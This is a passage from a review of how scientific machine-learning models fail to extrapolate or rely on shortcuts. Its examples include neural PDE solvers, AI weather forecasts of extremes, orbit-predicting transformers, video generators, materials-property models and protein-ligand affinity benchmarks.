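where δx is the grid spacing. Multiplying by φ and moving the error to the right-hand side of the equation adds a term (φδx/2) ∂²φ/∂x², which has the same form as viscosity. The solver therefore smooths the flow more than the physics does. In these experiments δx was 0.063 and ν was 0.03. At the training run's top speed of 2, the artificial viscosity was 0.063, about twice the real one.

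Mohan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in how they approximated the slope. One used the method that generated the training data, so its artificial viscosity matched the data's and the network had to supply only the real viscosity. The other used a sixth-order central scheme, which compares points on both sides and has a much smaller error, so its network had to supply the artificial viscosity as well.

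The more accurate method gave the worse model, which produced false oscillations even on the run used for training and failed completely when the starting speed was 13. The matched model stayed stable and captured most of the flow, though its error also grew steadily as the starting speed rose from 3 to 15.

A second equation, which describes tsunami waves near the equator, gave a similar result. The network learned a different term, and training compared only the final state with the data instead of working step by step. Giving the model a more accurate scheme than the one used to generate its training data made its predictions worse, with oscillations that grew as the wave speed moved further from the training value of 2.5.

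To examine stability, Mohan and colleagues calculated how much a tiny change in the flow grows over one step of the model. The largest growth factor is the size of the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian matrix, and a factor above 1 means that small errors grow. On the Burgers training run, the matched model's factor stayed close to 1, while the mismatched model's went above 1 less than a third of the way through. For the tsunami equation, they calculated growth over all 100 steps. At the training wave speed, it was about 20 for the matched model and 60 for the mismatched one. At a wave speed of 5, it reached about 300 for the mismatched model. An engineer could run this check before using a model, because it doesn't require correct answers for comparison.

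Mohan and colleagues infer that when such models work on new cases, it is often because their numerical errors happen to match those in the training data. The experiments give firmer support to a weaker claim, that the solver's scheme affects what the network has to learn and a mismatch can ruin the result. The Burgers failures may also have another explanation. Central schemes tend to oscillate near steep fronts when φδx/ν exceeds about 2, and in these runs it was about 4 at a speed of 2 and 27 at a speed of 13, so the mismatched model might have struggled even with a perfect viscosity term. Mohan and colleagues checked that none of their combinations of schemes was unstable by itself, which weakens this objection. Replacing the network with the exact viscosity term at every test speed would settle the question.

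The matched model's growing errors are harder to interpret. Mohan and colleagues trace them to truncation errors that depend on the starting state used in training. But the network was trained on only one run, with speeds up to 2, so the errors at a speed of 15 could also come from testing it outside its training range.

This case has a named cue and a relevant intervention, but a stronger, more direct test would train identical networks on two solvers' data for the same equation and check whether each network reproduced its own solver's errors. Mohan and colleagues expect the problem to affect other kinds of model, including large ones trained on data from many solvers, but they tested only networks embedded in a solver.

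### Storms stronger than any in the training data

AI weather models usually learn from ERA5, a record of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The AI model takes the state of the atmosphere at one time, predicts the state some hours later, and then uses that prediction as the next input. Its training does not use the equations that govern the atmosphere.

Tropical cyclones are useful for testing extrapolation because researchers can remove the strongest ones from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model based on Fourier layers, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. They trained one version on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same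 data without any Category 3 to 5 cyclones. Further versions lacked these storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the Western Pacific. The test storms were Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. These were much stronger than any cyclone left in the second version's training data, since Category 3 starts at sustained winds of about 178 km/h and Category 5 at about 252 km/h.

All versions were similarly accurate for global weather, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have distinguished between them. But the version trained on data with no strong storms anywhere couldn't forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. The research group concludes on its website, envfluids, that the model can't forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training set.

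This is an unusually well-controlled support gap, because the researchers created it themselves and had a version without the gap for comparison. The experiment doesn't identify the rule that FourCastNet used instead of the correct one.

The versions trained with strong storms missing from only one ocean basin showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin. This is some evidence against one shortcut, using location as a cue for how strong a storm can get, because a network that relied on it would have failed there. Sun and colleagues have since studied Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024, in a paper that *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites as in press. In its title, they attribute such forecasts to "translocation", which means applying what a model learned from events in one region to another.

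AI weather models can also make poor forecasts for storms of ordinary strength that behave unusually. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined the AI model Pangu-Weather on cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. The model may rely on a heuristic that favours the smooth paths most storms follow. Testing this would require changing the winds that steer the storm and checking whether the forecast track responds.

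### Record heat, cold and wind

The most extensive comparison uses real records instead of altered training data. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compares the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. These AI models match or beat HRES on many standard tests. The comparison covered thousands of record-breaking hot, cold and windy events (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

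HRES had smaller errors on these events at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models predicted hot records as too cool and cold records as too warm, and their errors grew with the margin by which an event broke the old record. Models whose outputs stay near the range of their training data would be expected to make such errors.

This design judges forecasts only on days when a record fell, which favours any model that often predicts extremes, including extremes that never happen. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models predicted too few records, so they underestimated how common such events were as well as how severe. The peer-reviewed version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), reaches the same conclusion.

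Extrapolation may not be the only cause. The models in the study were deterministic, so each gives a single forecast. Training a model to minimise squared error pushes it towards the average of the outcomes that could follow from the current weather, and that average is milder than the worst of them. Such a model could underpredict a heatwave even if its training data included hotter ones. A record for one place may also be an ordinary temperature somewhere else, so a local record isn't always a gap in the training data of a model trained on the whole globe. The study is therefore strong evidence of a failure on rare events and moderate evidence that missing training data caused it, but it doesn't identify a cue the models relied on.

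Earlier comparisons had given mixed results. In a May 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues cited work in which AI models had smaller errors than HRES for cyclone tracks, though other work found larger errors for cyclone intensity. AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave. When researchers test thousands of records, the result doesn't depend on which famous storm they chose.

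Probabilistic AI models, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one, don't have the same pull towards the average. Physics World reports that Zhang's group is now testing these models, although some of the newest belong to technology companies that haven't released them publicly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (October 2026) tested three of them, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The study scored forecasts by how closely the predicted range of outcomes matched what happened. The two operational AI models in the study scored better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, by a larger relative margin near cyclones than across the globe.

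This result goes against the idea that AI models are generally worse at extreme weather. It doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues, who removed all the strong storms from training, because many of the 178 cyclones probably resemble storms the models were trained on.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* also found signs of the training data in the forecasts. The operational models were trained first on ERA5 and then on the starting states of HRES. Their cyclone intensities still followed a distribution close to ERA5's, but the relationship between wind and pressure followed HRES. As with the solver errors Mohan and colleagues studied, a model can reproduce features of its dataset that differ from the real atmosphere, and they would count as correct in a test against the same dataset.

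Zhang's group proposes remedies including adding simulated extreme events to the training data and combining AI with physics-based models, according to a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026). The simulated events would supply examples of extremes that the training data lacks, but the models would also learn the simulator's errors about extremes.

### Clouds and convection in a warmer climate

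Climate projections have to extrapolate, because they are meant to describe conditions that nobody has measured yet. A global climate model divides the atmosphere into columns that are often about 100 km wide, too wide to show a single thunderstorm. It therefore needs a separate scheme to estimate how clouds and convection heat, dry or moisten each column. Researchers have trained networks to do this on data from detailed simulations. The inputs usually include temperature and specific humidity, which is the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air.

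Specific humidity causes trouble because its range changes with the climate. The maximum amount of water vapour in air rises by roughly 6% to 7% per degree of warming. Near sea level, air saturates at about 19.6 grams of vapour per kilogram at 25°C and about 24.9 grams at 29°C.

Suppose that the air near the surface is always close to 25°C in the training data. A network could then learn either of two rules for condensation:

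- Water condenses when the specific humidity exceeds 19.6 grams per kilogram.
- Water condenses when the relative humidity, the specific humidity as a share of the saturation value, reaches 100%.

Both rules fit the data. In a climate 4°C warmer, air with a relative humidity of 80% contains about 19.9 grams of vapour per kilogram. The first rule predicts condensation in this air, even though it is far from saturated. Real schemes are more complicated and also take temperature as an input, so a network could in principle compute the saturation value. But if warm, humid combinations are missing from the training data, training does not penalize the network for getting that value wrong there.

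Beucler and colleagues (2024), in *Climate-invariant machine learning*, change the inputs to help networks extrapolate to other climates. They replace specific humidity with relative humidity, whose range changes much less as the climate warms. For the same reason, they replace temperature with a measure of buoyancy, which indicates how readily air rises. In tests on data from three atmospheric models, networks with the transformed inputs stayed accurate across a wide range of climates, while networks with the raw inputs extrapolated poorly.

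The designers calculate the new input, relative humidity, from temperature, pressure and specific humidity, which were already available, so it adds no information. But it changes which rules are easy to learn and turns many unfamiliar inputs into familiar ones. Air at 80% relative humidity gives the network the same humidity value in both climates. The designers used their knowledge of physics to choose this input, because data from a single climate can't show which quantities will have the same relationship to the outputs in another.

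Beucler and colleagues tested the networks offline, by comparing their outputs with stored data. When a network runs inside a climate model, its errors also affect its later inputs. Lin and colleagues found that their networks crashed less often after training on three climates, and that using relative humidity as an input also improved results inside a climate model.

Researchers here identified specific inputs and showed what happens when they are replaced, which is more than most weather studies do. But specific humidity exceeds its training range in a warmer climate, so the failure is mainly a support gap. To show that a network uses the first condensation rule as a shortcut, researchers would have to vary temperature and specific humidity separately within their training ranges and check whether the predicted clouds follow relative humidity.

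## Models that predict motion without the law of motion

A planet orbiting a star follows a much simpler law than the weather does, so it is easier to check whether a network has learned that law. Johannes Kepler found in the early 17th century that planets move in ellipses, but he couldn't explain why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also covers many other kinds of motion. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits very accurately can also be adapted to calculate forces.

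### Ten million simulated solar systems

The records come from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. Each record lists the positions of the star and its planets at intervals of either a week or six months. Unlike the heated plate's records, these include many intermediate states, but they leave out the masses and forces.

The network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, with 109 million parameters. To make orbits resemble text, Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained the transformer to pick the bin of the next position. It achieved an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems, meaning that its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

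Newton's law gives the force as F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, and r is the distance between them. To test whether the transformer had learned this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, or continued its training on a new task. They supplied the correct forces on the planets of our solar system at 1% of the positions, and the transformer had to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, even though it only had to point each force at the sun and make it four times weaker at twice the distance. It didn't need the masses because the researchers had rescaled the forces so that the largest one on each planet was 1.

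They used symbolic regression to find out what law the predictions did follow. This method searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. For example, if the forces at distances 1, 2 and 3 are 36, 9 and 4, the search should return 36/r². They fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 solar systems, then ran the search on five random samples of its predictions. The search could combine the masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials.

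| Sample | Formula found for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of the five don't depend on distance. When Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

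The table is stronger evidence that the transformer didn't learn Newton's law than that it learned five other laws. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers follow no simple rule. Different samples of the same erratic predictions could easily produce different formulas.

Finding the right formula doesn't prove much about how a model works either. The comparison model was a nearest-neighbour method, which bases each prediction on the two most similar training cases. It contains no law of gravity, yet its predictions were accurate enough for the search to find Newton's formula. Symbolic regression can therefore check whether a model's outputs agree with a law over the sampled range, but not whether the model uses that law to calculate them.

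The comparison also favoured the nearest-neighbour method. A light planet and a heavy one at the same position and speed follow practically the same orbit, so the transformer couldn't infer a planet's mass from its positions. The masses varied by a factor of up to 10,000. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two correct forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. A physicist could calculate the orbit's other forces from either one, but the transformer had to store this information in its weights for 1,000 test orbits.

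Vafa and colleagues reduced this concern by training another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. The motion of each pair around its common centre should reveal both masses, but symbolic regression on the transformer's force predictions still gave a wrong law, m₁·e^(−r).

### The inductive bias probe

Predicting forces is only one task, and a network might fail at it for reasons specific to that task. Vafa and colleagues therefore developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which examines what kinds of rule a network tends to learn from a small amount of new data. It has four steps:

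1. Specify the true state behind each input, such as the masses, relative positions and relative velocities in a solar system.
2. Create many small datasets whose outputs depend only on that state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' predictions on new inputs to see whether inputs with the same state get the same predictions.

One test problem has five positions in a row. An input is a list of moves (left, right or stay) starting from position 1, and the state is the final position. The lists "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, while "right, right, stay" ends at position 3. In each small dataset, every position has a random label, 0 or 1. A network that keeps track of the position should give the first two lists the same label in every dataset and often give the third a different one.

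For problems like this, with a limited number of states and two possible outputs, the probe uses two measures:

- R-IB (respecting state) = the share of same-state pairs that get the same prediction.
- D-IB (distinguishing state) = 1 − the share of different-state pairs that get the same prediction.

Both measures are necessary, because a network that always answers 0 respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between any states. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. After training on lists of legal moves, the transformer always predicted a legal next move in the five-position problem, but it scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a summary of the list at every step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

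They also used the board game Othello, where the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the board. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time. Its R-IB score was 0.70, almost the same as the 0.71 for an identical network that had never trained on Othello games. Its D-IB score was 0.62, lower than that network's 0.84, so it was more likely to treat different boards alike.

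The boards the transformer treated alike tended to have the same legal moves. Its D-IB score was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. All five types of network showed this gap. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had pieces in the wrong places but still allowed exactly the right set of moves. The networks recovered enough of the board to list the legal moves, which was mostly what their original training required.

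For orbits, the outputs are numbers rather than labels, so the probe measures how similar two predictions are:

similarity(x, x′) = − average over datasets of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²

Here m_D is the copy of the network fine-tuned on dataset D. Vafa and colleagues created 100 datasets of 100 cases each and compared these similarities with those of a model that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

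### Bins, noise and long memories

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that much of this failure comes from the design of the experiment, specifically the bins, the way prediction errors build up, and how many past positions the transformer can use.

Each of the 7,000 bins is 0.014 astronomical units wide, or about 2 million kilometres, so Earth's orbit is about 140 bins across. The transformer represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which are random at the start of training. At that point, the lists for neighbouring bins are no more similar than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the transformer has to learn from examples which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the published network with a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of these numbers that matches a known quantity. The best match to the true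 coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86. A network with such imprecise coordinates would have trouble calculating distances, which it needs to apply Newton's law.

They studied the effect of bins in more detail on simple waves. With D training positions and V bins, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

so doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. This formula comes from small networks with up to 1,024 bins, and the benefit of more data slowed down considerably in larger experiments.

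Using the coordinates themselves removes the need to learn a map, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors add up over a long orbit because the network uses each predicted position as an input for the next. Bins limit these errors by restricting the output to a fixed set of positions. When the network used continuous coordinates instead, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to tolerate such errors. With a well-chosen amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins for every training set size they tried.

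The improved network still didn't represent forces very precisely. When the network could use 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the forces with an R² of about 0.9, but the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it, as Kepler might have done.

Newton's law doesn't need a long history. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

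r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM·Δt²·r(t)/|r(t)|³

where r(t) is now the planet's position relative to the star and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. For a planet at (1, 0) on a circular orbit, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, the straight line leads to a horizontal coordinate of 1.02. Gravity reduces it by 0.04 to 0.98, which is correct to three decimal places.

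When Liu and colleagues limited the network to the last two positions, the probes recovered the forces with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipses with an R² of about 0.9. But this network predicted orbits less accurately than the one with the long history, because a fit to many positions is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the best predictions would therefore have meant choosing the one that fits ellipses.

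### What the exchange settles

The reply is good evidence that general-purpose transformers can represent gravitational forces, and that the number of past positions strongly affects whether they do. It doesn't show that the same fix would work on the original data, because Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, while Vafa and colleagues used masses between 0.5 and 5 times the sun's. When the mass varies, two positions show how fast a planet is moving but not how hard the star pulls on it, so a network would need at least a third.

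The length of the time step also matters. A planet 0.3 astronomical units from a star like the sun completes an orbit in about 60 days. If observations are six months apart, it orbits about three times between them, so the formula for short steps is useless. Liu and colleagues used a single, shorter interval.

The two groups also measured different things. A linear probe can show that a network contains information about forces, but not that the network uses it. Fine-tuning shows whether a network can easily use what it learned for a new task. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, so it is unclear whether their short-history network would pass the inductive bias probe.

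Fine-tuning is an imperfect test of what a network had already learned, because it changes the weights. A network may contain the relevant information in a form that a few examples can't bring out, or it may learn the new task entirely from the fine-tuning data. The amount of fine-tuning data also affects the result. With 10 examples per dataset, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 on R-IB and 0.36 on D-IB, but with 500 examples it scored 0.58 and 0.85.

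Another result suggests that the Othello transformer had more information about the board than the probe indicated. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict whether black or white had more pieces. It was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for an identical network without the earlier training. The probe is therefore more useful for measuring how readily a network uses the true state than for deciding whether it contains any information about it.

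Whether fitting ellipses counts as a shortcut depends on the intended task. If designers only want to predict how a single planet moves around a star, the ellipse is a valid law that works for orbits of any size. It is narrower than Newton's law because it doesn't apply when other planets pull strongly or a rocket engine fires. A network that only fits ellipses has therefore learned a shortcut if its designers wanted a general model of gravity.

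Pushing the planet in the middle of an orbit would distinguish the two rules. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 at speed 1, again with GM = 1, and a push in the direction of motion raises its speed to 1.2. Newton's law then gives an ellipse that reaches a distance of 2.57. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would make errors because some of those positions predate the push, while one that uses only the last two would recover after two new observations. Both orbits lie within the range that Liu and colleagues used for training, so this would be a correlation shift, in which the old positions look normal but no longer predict the planet's path.

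Liu and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that a model must learn the underlying mechanism to handle radically new situations. The nonsensical force formulas are weak evidence of a shortcut by the standards used for image classifiers, because nobody identified a cue and changed it. Experiments with video come closer to meeting those standards.

### Balls that turn into squares

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on simulated moving shapes. The generators received the first three frames of each video and had to produce the rest. They were small by current standards, with 22 to 456 million parameters, but the controlled training data make the results easy to interpret.

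In the simplest videos, a ball moved at constant speed. After training on 3 million videos, a network with 310 million parameters had an average speed error of 0.012 on new videos of the same kind, barely above the 0.010 error of the measurement method itself. For ball sizes and speeds outside the training range, the error was 0.427. More data and larger networks didn't reliably reduce it. With 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million training videos, a medium-sized network had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358.

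Other experiments gave some idea of the rule behind these failures, which occurred on inputs the training data didn't cover. When the training speeds were 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, balls that started at a speed in between tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two ranges. With a smaller gap, the network handled most of the missing speeds correctly. In another experiment, the network trained only on fast balls, including mirror images that moved the other way. In its predictions, some slow balls then reversed direction after the initial frames. Kang and colleagues conclude that the network imitated the most similar training videos instead of learning that speed stays constant.

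They then tested which features determine similarity. In one training set, all balls were red and all squares were blue. In all 1,400 test cases, a blue ball at the start of the video turned into a blue square, or a red square turned into a red ball. In a similar experiment with colour and size, all 202 test objects kept their colour and changed their size. Comparing the features in pairs ranked them, from most to least influential, as colour, size, speed and shape.

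This is much stronger evidence for a shortcut than an error outside the training range. The colours and shapes were all familiar, and only their combination was new. The researchers identified colour as a cue, changed its link to shape, and got the error expected from a model that relies on colour. A rule that keeps each object's shape would have fitted the training videos just as well.

Colour may have taken priority because it is easier to extract. Changing an object's colour changes all of its pixels, while a ball and a square of the same width differ in only about a fifth of the square's pixels. The order of priority may therefore depend on the shapes, sizes and speeds in the experiment, and it could differ in other networks.

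Variety in the training data helped the model with new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues generated scenes in which four of eight types of object fall and collide, and people judged whether the model's videos looked physically wrong. For combinations missing from training, the share of wrong-looking videos fell from 67% to 10% when the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

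### Tests of newer video models

Larger video models, trained on real footage, still make some errors of this kind. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) tested a fine-tuned version of the video model Cosmos by removing the ground from a scene. Objects often hung in the air, while a simulator that explicitly tracks the scene in three dimensions still produced plausible motion. One possible explanation is that the video model learned that objects stop at a certain place in the image, whether or not anything is there to stop them.

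*Principia* (2026) includes tests that compare two objects. In one generated video, a spring pushes apart two blocks of different mass, but both travel a similar distance. Some comparisons were correct, such as a solid cylinder rolling down faster than a hollow one. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models generally did worse when a scene involved several laws in sequence than when it involved one. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws were the same.

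*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 video models on 1,232 real videos and reversed copies of them. It measured how often each model reconstructed the reversed version less accurately from a noisy copy, which indicates that the model assigns it a lower probability. Several models did better than chance, but people were better at telling whether a video was playing forwards or backwards.

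A model could do well on this test by learning which way things usually move. Xie and colleagues therefore compared videos that show a clear cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, with videos that don't, such as a car driving along a road. A model that recognises causes should assign reversal a lower probability in the first group than in the second. LTX-Video and Hunyuan-Video did well on the overall test but poorly on this comparison. Larger and newer models tended to rank higher on both measures combined, so the 2024 finding that scale didn't help may not apply to every aspect of physics.

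The best evidence that video models can learn a law comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They fine-tuned six video models on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models were given the ceiling's movement, but the training loss contained no equation of motion. Before fine-tuning, none of the models could produce a normal swing. Afterwards, all six reproduced the resonance that occurs when the shaking matches the lamp's natural frequency, and five also kept the lamp on the correct arc.

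The most demanding test used a small effect that simple formulas for a pendulum leave out. A wide swing takes slightly longer than a narrow one, approximately

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ²/16)

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ is the largest angle in radians. The exact period is 7.1% longer at 60° than at 10°. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos, but five of the models reproduced it.

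Li and colleagues also changed the ceiling's movement halfway through, by halving it, stopping it or replacing it with another movement. The model Wan followed 60 of 63 changes accurately, and four others each followed between 53 and 63. The weakest, SANA, followed 27. A model that only continued a familiar video would have failed this test.

These results don't directly contradict the experiments with balls and squares, because those generators had trained only on simple simulated shapes, while the six newer models had already trained on large video collections. The lamp experiment used one kind of system with carefully chosen training data, so it doesn't show that the same models have learned other laws from ordinary footage.

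A prediction can fail for reasons other than a missing law. When Li and colleagues gave Hunyuan a single frame of a lamp released from rest at 60°, the lamp didn't move. When they supplied two seconds of correct swinging that ended in the same position, it swung properly and its period lengthened with the angle. The model could continue the motion but couldn't predict from one frame that the lamp would fall. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* that most video models don't keep a separate record of the scene's physical state and have to rely on earlier frames. A test that used only single frames would have wrongly suggested that Hunyuan had learned nothing about how a lamp swings.

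## Shortcuts in models of molecules and materials

The cue in the video experiments was a visible colour, but chemical data can also contain cues that aren't in the input, such as who made a material and when. *Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026) tested whether such cues could explain the accuracy of models that predict material properties.

Research groups specialise in particular materials. If one group makes most of the efficient solar cells and its materials have a recognisable composition, a model could learn to identify the group's work and predict high efficiency from that. Drug chemistry may have the same problem. *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (Blevins and Quigley, 2025) argues that individual chemists' styles distort tests of models that predict a molecule's biological activity.

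Jablonka trained three models for each property:

1. The direct model predicts the property from chemical descriptors, which are numbers calculated from a material's formula or structure.
2. The metadata model predicts the authors, journal and publication year from the same descriptors.
3. The proxy model predicts the property from the metadata model's guesses.

During testing, the proxy model never received the real authors, journal or year. If it does about as well as the direct model, the direct model's accuracy isn't evidence that it learned chemistry, because a model could get the same score by relying on bibliographic information. The five tasks covered metal-organic frameworks (MOFs, porous crystals of metal atoms joined by organic molecules), perovskite solar cells, light-emitting molecules for displays, and batteries.

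| Task | Records | Result of the bibliographic route |
|---|---|---|
| Is a MOF among the 10% most heat-resistant? | 3,131 | Accuracy 0.901, direct model 0.923 |
| Is a perovskite among the 10% most efficient? | 4,753 | Accuracy 0.900, direct model 0.899 |
| Does a MOF survive removal of its solvent? | 2,179 | Accuracy 0.655, above the baseline but below the direct model |
| Wavelength of a light-emitting molecule | 2,119 | Error between the direct model's and that of always predicting the average |
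| Battery capacity | 33,701 | No better than always predicting the average |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that always answers "no" to a top-10% question is also right about 90% of the time. Jablonka's baseline guessed "yes" at random 10% of the time, so its accuracy is only 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which makes both models look better than they are. For perovskites, neither model's accuracy shows that it learned anything. Jablonka notes that the size of the effect depends on the measure, and that for heat resistance it shrinks or disappears under other measures or when the models predict the actual temperature.

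The solvent and wavelength results are more convincing because the predicted bibliography beat simple guessing in both cases. The metadata model also identified authors well. For the light-emitting molecules, it was 55% accurate among the 1,000 most prolific authors. The predicted bibliography explains none of the results in the battery data, so this kind of shortcut isn't inevitable.

The direct model may not use authorship even if the proxy model succeeds. The proxy model predicts the author from the descriptors, so its prediction can carry chemical information. For example, the framework UiO-66 is named after the University of Oslo. It contains zirconium, whose strong bonds with oxygen help the framework resist heat. A model that predicts "Oslo" may be detecting a zirconium framework, and the prediction of high stability would then have a sound chemical basis. Researchers could separate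 the two explanations by testing the direct model on groups or years missing from its training data. Jablonka recommends such tests, but the main comparisons used random splits, which put the same groups in training and testing.

### Predicting how strongly a molecule binds

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein. A binding model takes a protein and a small molecule, called a ligand, and predicts either how strongly they bind (the affinity) or the three-dimensional structure they form together. The training records usually contain only the bound structure and its measured affinity, not how the ligand entered the protein's pocket or which forces held it there.

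Researchers express affinity as pK = −log₁₀ K, where K is, in the simplest case, the concentration at which the ligand occupies half of the protein molecules. A ligand with a pK of 9 reaches half occupancy at a thousandth of the concentration required at a pK of 6. An error of 1 in pK is therefore a tenfold error in K.

Many affinity models train on PDBbind, whose 2020 version contains 19,443 complexes. They are usually tested on CASF-2016, which has 285 complexes: 57 proteins with five ligands each. The correlations and errors of older methods in the table *Metrics computed on the CASF 2016* imply that the affinities in this test have a standard deviation of about 2.18. A model that always predicted the average would have a root-mean-square error of the same size, which serves as a baseline for the results below.

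In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) trained a network called GEMS on PDBbind and got an error of 1.223. When they deleted the protein from every input and retrained the network, the error rose only to 1.424. Relative to always predicting the average, the full network explained about 69% of the variation in affinity, and the ligand-only network about 57%.

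Some of that information is legitimate, because larger ligands can make more contacts with a protein and tend to bind more strongly. But a ligand-only model predicts the same affinity between a given ligand and every protein, so it can't help a chemist find a drug that binds its target but not other proteins.

A model can also score well by looking up similar cases. Graber and colleagues wrote a simple search that finds the five most similar training complexes and averages their affinities. Its error was 1.517, and a search for the five most similar ligands, ignoring the proteins, did almost as well, with an error of 1.539.

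In *Robustly interrogating machine learning-based scoring functions*, Durant, Boyles and colleagues (2025) compared five published affinity models with baselines that could learn only a dataset's biases. The baselines were about as accurate as the published models on almost all the benchmarks. They conclude that the published models learn only dataset biases, which goes a little further than the evidence, because models with equal scores can use different rules.

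### Removing the overlap from PDBbind

Graber and colleagues found nearly 600 pairs of very similar training and test complexes, involving 49% of the CASF-2016 and CASF-2013 test complexes. They built a filtered training set, PDBbind CleanSplit, by removing every training complex that met three conditions relative to some test complex:

- The proteins have a structural similarity (TM score) above 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1.
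- T + (1 − d) > 0.8, where T is the chemical similarity of the ligands, also from 0 to 1, and d measures the distance between the two ligands' atoms, in ångströms, after the proteins are aligned.
- The affinities differ by at most 1.

The supplement to *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* gives the example of a training complex and a test complex with a TM score of 0.99, identical ligands (T = 1) and a distance of 0.33 Å. The second quantity is therefore 1.67, far above the threshold. The affinities differ by only 0.27, so a model that memorised the training complex would predict the test complex's affinity almost exactly.

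The filter also removed training complexes whose ligand was nearly identical to a test ligand and had a similar affinity, whatever the protein. In total it removed 711 complexes, about 4% of the training data. A second filter removed another 1,451 to reduce repetition within the training set. The table shows the errors on CASF-2016 before and after both filters.

| Method | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
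|---|---|---|
| Average of five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Average of five most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS, ligand only | 1.424 | 1.572 |

Pafnucy, a well-known model from 2018, lost the most accuracy. GenScore, a newer model, lost much less. Its error on CleanSplit was 1.362, and its correlation with the measured affinities was 0.780. *Harnessing pre-trained models for accurate prediction of protein-ligand binding affinity* lists its published correlation as 0.837.

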